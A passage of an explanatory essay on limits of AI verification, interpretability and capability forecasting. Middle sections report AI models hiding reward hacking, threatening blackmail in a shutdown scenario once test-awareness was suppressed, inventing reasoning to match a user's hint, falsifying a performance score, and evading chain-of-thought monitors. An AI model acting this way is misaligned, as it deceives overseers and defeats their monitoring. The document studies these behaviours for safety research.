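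*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) both concern spreading verification over many processors, but more hardware helps little in the worst case. When a verifier has to check every pattern, a thousand times as many processors would let it handle only ten more units.

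*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between verification tools, in which eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems. The best tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but the claims they verify are usually narrow. A typical claim is that no change of up to 1% in each pixel of a particular photograph will alter the network's label for it. Proving this doesn't establish that the label is right, or that the network will do well on another photograph.

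Verification of language models is much less advanced. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified result at the scale of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, but the result covers only one skill, closing quotation marks. The researchers verified a circuit they had constructed, rather than the mechanism that training had produced. The proof holds only for a declared set of inputs, and they found an input outside that set on which it fails.

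### Writing down "harmful"

The researchers could write each property of the drone networks as inequalities involving the network's inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft, and its scores for possible manoeuvres. Nobody knows how to write "harmful" in that form. In Franco and Gershenson's example, Alice may call a program safe if it damages Bob but spares her, and both may call a program safe if it hurts Eve, whom neither had thought about.

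Whether a text causes harm often depends on the reader. One person might use a list of household chemicals that give off poisonous gas when mixed to avoid an accident, while another might use it to hurt someone. A verifier given only the text can't determine which of them is reading it.

Developers therefore substitute something they can measure. Melo and colleagues mention game-playing systems that were rewarded for their score because it was easier to specify than finishing the game. These systems found ways to raise the score without finishing. A valid proof that a system always maximised its score wouldn't show whether it finished the game.

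### Missing shortcuts and small errors

Even when a computer can work out what a system will do, the quickest way may be to run the system. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls this computational irreducibility, a main theme of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. Some calculations do have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 1,000, it replaces 999 additions and gives 500,500.

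Wolfram's best-known example of a process that seems to have no shortcut is Rule 30. It starts from a row of white cells with a single black cell in the middle, and each new row depends on the one above. A cell turns black if either its upper left neighbour is black or at least one of the cells directly above and to the upper right is black, but not both. The middle column looks random. Nobody has found a way to get its millionth cell without working through the earlier rows, but it hasn't been proved impossible.

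Forecasting an irreducible process takes as much computation as running it, but a forecaster with a faster computer can still get the answer first. A system expressive enough to run any program can also run simple ones, as a laptop does when it runs a perfectly predictable calculator. Expressiveness therefore does not guarantee unpredictability, although *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* presents a proof that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways.

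Chaos, which limits forecasts of the double pendulum, is a separate problem that arises because people never know the starting point exactly. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of weather from a printed value of 0.506 instead of the stored 0.506127, and before long the new run looked nothing like the old one. The same thing happens with a rule that fits on one line:

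x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the gap between them roughly doubles with each step on average, so after about 23 steps one sequence can't be used to predict the other. Yet for almost any starting value, over the long run a third of the values fall below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75. A small error changes when values fall in each range but not how often, so the long-run average stays at 0.5.

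Climate is predictable in the same way. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the average temperature depends on sunlight and hardly at all on today's winds. Rule 30 also seems to have a stable average, since about half of the middle cells computed so far are black. Such averages hold only while the conditions behind them stay the same. More carbon dioxide in the air shifts the climate, and new users or new tools can shift a model's error rate.

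There is no known general way to find the thousandth word of a language model's answer without generating the first 999, and changing one word near the beginning can substantially change the rest. Even so, the percentage of questions a model gets right on a large test usually changes little from one run to the next.

### What this means for actual models

The halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass through a language model, because the pass always ends. It is more relevant to an agent with tools, but in practice the agent runs out of memory and time long before the difference between "very long" and "forever" matters. If a company claimed to sell a tool that could determine whether any given program would ever cause harm, a buyer could reject the claim without testing the tool. If the claim covered only one agent with fixed limits and a precisely stated rule, she couldn't reject it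 on the same grounds and would have to look at the proof.

The results on how much computation verification requires are more relevant, but they concern the worst case. Franco and Gershenson show that deciding whether an agent with fixed limits is safe can be PSPACE-complete, even when the verifier can read the agent's full description. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be even harder than NP-complete ones. They prove this result by constructing agents whose behaviour encodes hard logical puzzles. Nobody built today's models to be hard to verify, and they may contain regularities that would make some proofs short, as the drone networks did despite their 2^300 possible patterns. They may also contain too few for any useful proof about a large model. Researchers can find out only by examining trained networks.

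## How much of a trained model people can understand

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can ever fully understand an advanced AI system. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls the same difficulty for the listener "incomprehensibility", meaning that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of such a decision.

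His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and every weight is exact, but it only copies the network and doesn't help the applicant. Naming just the two most important facts is easier to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and a network that used only those two might have decided differently.

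He supports this with a result about compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones (including the empty string), so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened description of the model and its input, some decisions have no exact explanation.

The counting argument is correct, but it is about strings in general. A string of a million zeros is very easy to shorten, and the argument doesn't show whether a particular trained network is more like that string or a random one. People can also explain a decision accurately without describing the whole system. Suppose the mortgage network adds up points for each fact and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. One applicant's debts subtract 9 points, and the other 99 facts could never add more than 6. Then "you owe too much" is an accurate explanation of the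 refusal, because no change in the other facts would have altered it. If another applicant misses by a tenth of a point after dozens of small gains and losses, there may be no such short explanation. So even for a very simple system, Yampolskiy is right about some decisions and wrong about others.

A complete explanation would let someone reproduce everything the system does, while a sufficient one answers a particular question. Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on who is asking. If a network refuses someone a loan, a sentence about their debts may be enough for them, but a regulator who suspects that the network uses postcodes as a stand-in for race learns nothing from it.

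Yampolskiy also describes the ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a proof that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves would show that the move is good, but not how the program chose it. People who worry about a system's aims need to know how it chooses.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why she should believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if a being like her could never know them all. In these terms, Yampolskiy claims that advanced AI is essentially opaque to humans, not just opaque for now.

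Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes knowing the algorithm a system follows as a whole, knowing how its code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. For neural networks, people lack knowledge of the algorithm, which interpretability researchers try to supply.

### How researchers read a model

While a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, one for each unit in the layer. Most units respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a model one unit at a time. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many units. Each pattern can be treated as a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but when n is in the thousands,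 far more than n can be nearly perpendicular. Patterns that are nearly perpendicular hardly interfere with each other as long as only a few are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these patterns. It rewrites the activations h as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f, which is never negative, is how strongly that pattern is present. Training looks for the values that minimise

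|h − (f₁d₁ + … + f_k d_k)|² + λ(f₁ + … + f_k)

The squared term penalises inaccuracy and the other term penalises using many patterns, so most of the f values end up at zero. Researchers call the patterns features. To label a feature, they read the texts in which it is strongest. If these are all about Texas, they label it "Texas". The label is a guess and can be too broad. For example, one feature labelled "Texas" responded mainly to Texan law and government.

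A linear probe is simpler. Someone collects examples that have a certain property, such as requests for help with something harmful, and examples that don't. A computer then finds weights w and a constant b for which σ(w·h + b) best separates the two groups, where h is the model's activations and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the probe also separates new examples, the activations contain information about the property. But the model may not use that information, and a probe can only detect a property that somebody thought to look for.

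Researchers test whether the model uses a feature by changing that feature and observing the output. They might suppress the "Texas" feature, or replace it with "California", and leave everything else alone. If the answer changes in the expected way, the feature was helping to produce it.

### One answer, traced

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, combined these techniques to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for part of each layer. For a given prompt, they could calculate how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of others. They removed the connections that made little difference and grouped similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

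One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out the state and then the capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and the two paths meet in features that promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two steps.

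The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph's account on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would probably not respond this way. *ADAG* (2026) reports very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and presents a way to automate the grouping and labelling that people had done by hand.

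Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement about prompts they chose, and it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens inside the model. The stand-in model doesn't match the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so the graphs don't explain why the model drew on a particular word of the prompt.

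A trained person needs an hour or two to understand a graph, and each graph explains the choice of a single word. At one hour per word, studying 100,000 words of an agent's output would take about 50 working years. Without automation, people can study only a few selected moments.

Researchers have also used the method to learn about a model's goals. Another team had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to keep quiet about it. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only 1 of the 100 when they removed the dialogue format. One of the flaws was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed the features related to the flaws, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. But they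 already knew which goal the other team had trained into the model, and finding an unknown one would be harder.

### When simpler tools do better

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder's output against. So in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the method helped with a practical task, recognising harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some of the test examples used tricks for getting round a model's rules that did not appear in the training examples.

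A linear probe on all the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar kinds of examples but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which would have made the task too easy.

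As a result, Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Similarly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several of the method's apparent successes with simpler techniques. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple methods also beat sparse autoencoders at steering, which means altering a model's output in a chosen direction.

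These results are evidence against the idea that features are the concepts a model really works with. If they were, a few of them should have been enough to recognise a harmful request. The probe that performed best was good enough for the practical task of predicting which requests were harmful, but it doesn't explain how the model handles them. Features are more useful to researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for, and Anthropic still relies on them. Der, Kamath and Thompson describe in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* how researchers start from a worrying transcript, look for active features that might explain it, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts.

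### Words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The matrix J_ℓ measures how a slight change in layer ℓ's activations at word t affects the final layer at word t and every later word t′. It is averaged over a thousand texts to find effects that don't depend on one context. Multiplying the layer's activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary gives a ranked list, with the words the model is disposed to use at the top, even if it never uses them.

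When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a pattern for "spider" appears partway through its layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in four questions changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so the model had evidently used one representation of the country for all four. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

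These patterns represent only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. People still cannot read most of the remaining activity. They also miss some concepts, because the basic method finds only those that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

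In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant who discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the lists before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour thus seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, and nobody could have known that from its answers alone.

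### What a model writes about its reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without special tools. How much they learn from it depends on how closely it matches the computation that produces the answer.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer doesn't always match the computation it used. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Some features estimated that the sum was near 92, while others used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. In training, it had learned to add and, separately, to imitate people's explanations of addition.

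The model gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use it as scratch paper. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can compute. Longer calculations have to continue in the text the model writes, so for long problems that text is more likely to contain the steps that affected the answer.

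A model's chain of thought can misrepresent how it reached its answer. One problem asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model had no way to calculate that cosine. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph of its computation indicated that it had got this by working backwards from 4. The true value (in radians) is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's answer changed too. On a similar problem with a square root that it could calculate, the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Both chains of thought looked like ordinary arithmetic, and the researchers could tell that one was invented only by running these tests.

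Someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour needs signs of it to appear in the model's chain of thought, but doesn't need every step to be accurate. Researchers call the extent to which these signs appear "monitorability". In a set of 13 evaluations, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring only its outputs. OpenAI also found that reasoning models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which was reassuring because it makes signs of misbehaviour harder for them to leave out.

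GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and reports a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

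OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that the model can do so, not that it tends to. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also saw no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. But if a model can keep signs of bad behaviour out of its chain of thought, their absence is weaker evidence that it is behaving well. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

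The trade outlet Forkast reports that Astra runs part of its computation in internal loops, though OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If the report is right, the model can carry out more steps before it has to write anything down, which weakens the scratch-paper argument. Even an accurate record may also be too long for people to read in full if it is as large as the one left by the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

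### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A computation may also be hard to understand because it uses ideas that nobody has had. Yampolskiy suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since no person has ever scored so high, and that the practical limit may be much lower. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn some of the ideas that AlphaZero uses. AlphaZero is a superhuman DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

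The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero examines many continuations before it moves, and the researchers looked for directions that separated the continuations it preferred from those it rejected. From these, they chose the direction whose numbers had the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of the numbers at zero. They then discarded concepts that human games already contained and concepts that another AI program couldn't learn from examples.

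Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues give.

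| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Altogether, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 after studying. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a black pawn could drive it away. The pawn's advance weakened Black's position, and the bishop then retreated to a better square. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the better square, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the calculations. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four after studying.

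Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on a different concept before studying that concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. Some players mentioned the right move in their notes but chose another, perhaps out of habit.

The gain is good evidence that people can learn some knowledge found only in a machine, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The researchers had also selected concepts that another program could learn, so we can't infer from the result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and they learned from examples without anyone putting the concepts into words.

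### Whether understanding can keep up

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a case for optimism in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He conceded that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", which *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. But he pointed to rapid progress, from studying single units in image models to tracing steps in a commercial language model. He expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. He also feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

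Amodei's hope could be fulfilled even if Yampolskiy is right. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole brain, and a developer might detect deception without understanding the whole model. Some later work fits this hope. In a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score, and Anthropic found "manipulation" among the words it was disposed to use as it typed the false values. But the falsification was also plain from what the model did to the file, so this case doesn't show that the method can find what other checks miss.

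Some researchers doubt that a model contains a tidy set of concepts. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether "true concepts" exist at all, though they think an approximate account could still be useful. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, and that describing it accurately seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph. They reached a dilemma much like Yampolskiy's by examining a model rather than by proof.

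It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to understand. A direct test would apply one method to models of several sizes and compare how much it explained. The results so far are mixed, and mostly come from different methods applied to different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, so a researcher who understands one feature learns about several languages at once. But Lindsey and colleagues expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess in advance. Automated labelling may reduce the work, but someone still has to check the labels.

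For a safety decision, what matters most is how often a method would find a serious fault if there were one. Suppose that 10% of models have such a fault, and that a scan detects 30% of the faults and never raises a false alarm. (These figures are invented.) After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a fault is

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7.2%

which is not much lower than before. With a detection rate of 95%, it would be about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues say that a clean result from their method should change people's minds only modestly, because it could easily have missed the problem. Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models whose faults they already know, such as those with planted goals, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

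## Predicting a model's skills before it is trained

Interpretability researchers need a trained model to examine, but developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they spend months training it. Their best evidence is a set of smaller models they have trained in the same way. They can use these to forecast the new model's loss quite well, but its skills are much harder to forecast.

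### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured each one's loss on text it had not seen. When training data and computing power were plentiful, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights and N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whatever size the model was before. A curve like this is called a power law, and it becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so people can extend it with a ruler. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of data and for compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The arrangement of the layers mattered little. With N fixed, they could change the ratio of a network's width to its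 depth by a factor of 40 and the loss would move by only a few percent.

This formula can't hold forever, because it falls towards zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since many different words can follow "She walked into the". The second term is the loss added by having only N weights, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

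DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993, so the shortage of data (0.251) added far more to the loss than the shortage of weights (0.052). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so DeepMind could use a similar amount of compute to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives that model a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

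Kaplan and colleagues would have advised against training Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues later built. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times larger with only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training step size as a run goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Their curves fitted their own runs very well, but better training could have produced better models with the same compute.

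The second formula has weaknesses too. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend among their larger models but did not account for it in their fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, also disputes their confidence intervals.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecast made with such a curve is now more than three years old. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the company fitted

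L(C) = aC^b + c

to a set of small runs, where C is compute, b is negative and c is again a floor. None of the small runs used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss fell very close to the curve. OpenAI published no figure for the error, though, and kept GPT-4's size and compute secret, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust.

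The company also forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions and runs each answer to see if it works. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI found that

−(average of log(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

with α and k fitted to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which is the one the company chose to graph, and nearly as good for most of the others. The main miss was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

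This method could forecast only how much better GPT-4 would get at problems that small models already solved occasionally. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI had to exclude any problem that a model in the fit had never solved in many attempts.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

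### Why a known loss leaves skills open

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its probability for those answers rises from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on each answer falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.00045. A slight improvement in placing commas could lower the average by more.

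Still, models with the same loss tend to have the same skills, as long as they learned from the same data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same body of text and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. When they plotted score against loss, the three models' points fell on the same curve.

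On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, however, including MMLU (four-option exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. A developer whose models were all above that loss might have forecast the next model's loss accurately without learning whether its scores on those four benchmarks would improve.

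### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several tenfold increases in compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose sharply at about 10^23, so the threshold also differed between the two developers' models.

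Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Scores had not improved with model size, so its developers reasonably concluded that more scale would not help. They suspected the design, in which the model reads text in one direction only, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads both ways. Their conclusion about scale proved wrong when Google's later model PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, beat chance.

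A technique can also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more, so a developer who tried it on small models would have dropped it.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer needs L tokens in a row to be right, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

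chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves steadily down the first column. A tester who gives credit only for perfect answers sees almost nothing and then a leap. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

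Small tests make improvement with model size look more sudden. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the improvement with size was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

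Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they noticed that small models assigned more and more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, because many of their examples were questions with one-word answers, which don't require a model to get a string of tokens right.

Later results suggest that performance on some tasks does change abruptly, even when measured with smooth scores. Du and colleagues tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. When they replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability of the right option, performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below about 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several smooth measures at once.

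*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. As a model improves, the probability it gives the right answer might rise from 0.02 to 0.20 while the probability it gives a tempting wrong answer rises from 0.01 to 0.30. The model would then get the question wrong despite giving the right answer a higher probability than before. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to forecast the probabilities of both the right and wrong answers.

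So Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the famous jumps, especially in arithmetic, but their argument doesn't hold for every task. Even where their explanation is right, the jump still matters. A program with one wrong character may not run, so someone who needs a working program cares about the last column of the table.

Their argument gives a forecaster something to measure while the scores are still flat. She can extend the curve for p and convert it into a predicted score, but the conversion magnifies her errors. If she forecasts a p of 0.95 and the true value is between 0.94 and 0.96, the chance of a perfect 20-token answer is between 29% and 44%. In general, for an answer of L tokens, a small percentage error in p becomes a percentage error about L times larger in the predicted score, so long answers are the hardest to forecast.

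### Attempts to bridge the gap

Meta used a version of this idea for its 2024 flagship, a model with 405 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two steps:

1. Train small models with up to 10^22 operations, measure how much probability each gives to the correct answers in a benchmark, and fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of that probability to compute.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the same quantity to the benchmark score, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 family.

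Meta's flagship used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. The forecast of its score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low. That is impressive, but Meta shows the result for only this benchmark. The second step of the forecast also relied on scores from Llama 2 models, which were much stronger than the small runs and so provided data at higher levels of performance. A developer training a model better than any before it would have less of this data to use.

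Errors in the first step carry over into the second. To avoid this, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues skipped the middle quantity and fitted a power law directly to the logarithm of the score in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). In tests at Apple on models with up to 17 billion weights and a fixed ratio of data to weights, the direct fit extrapolated better than the two-step method.

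*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such curves remain useful by repeating the same forecast from smaller and smaller models. On the benchmark it examined, forecasts of the pass rate were useful as long as the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When the fit used only models below that threshold, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

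Small runs still cost money, and outsiders can't train them on a company's private data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used existing public models instead. They inferred a few numbers for each model's underlying abilities from its scores on standard benchmarks, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes a model with one number. They then related compute to those numbers, and those numbers to scores on the task they wanted to predict. This method draws on far more models than one developer could train, but it assumes that the next model will combine its abilities in much the same way as earlier ones.

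None of these methods gets far with a task on which every existing model is at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information even then. If they trained a model briefly on examples of the task, it began to beat chance at a higher loss than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened. They described the score by

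score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

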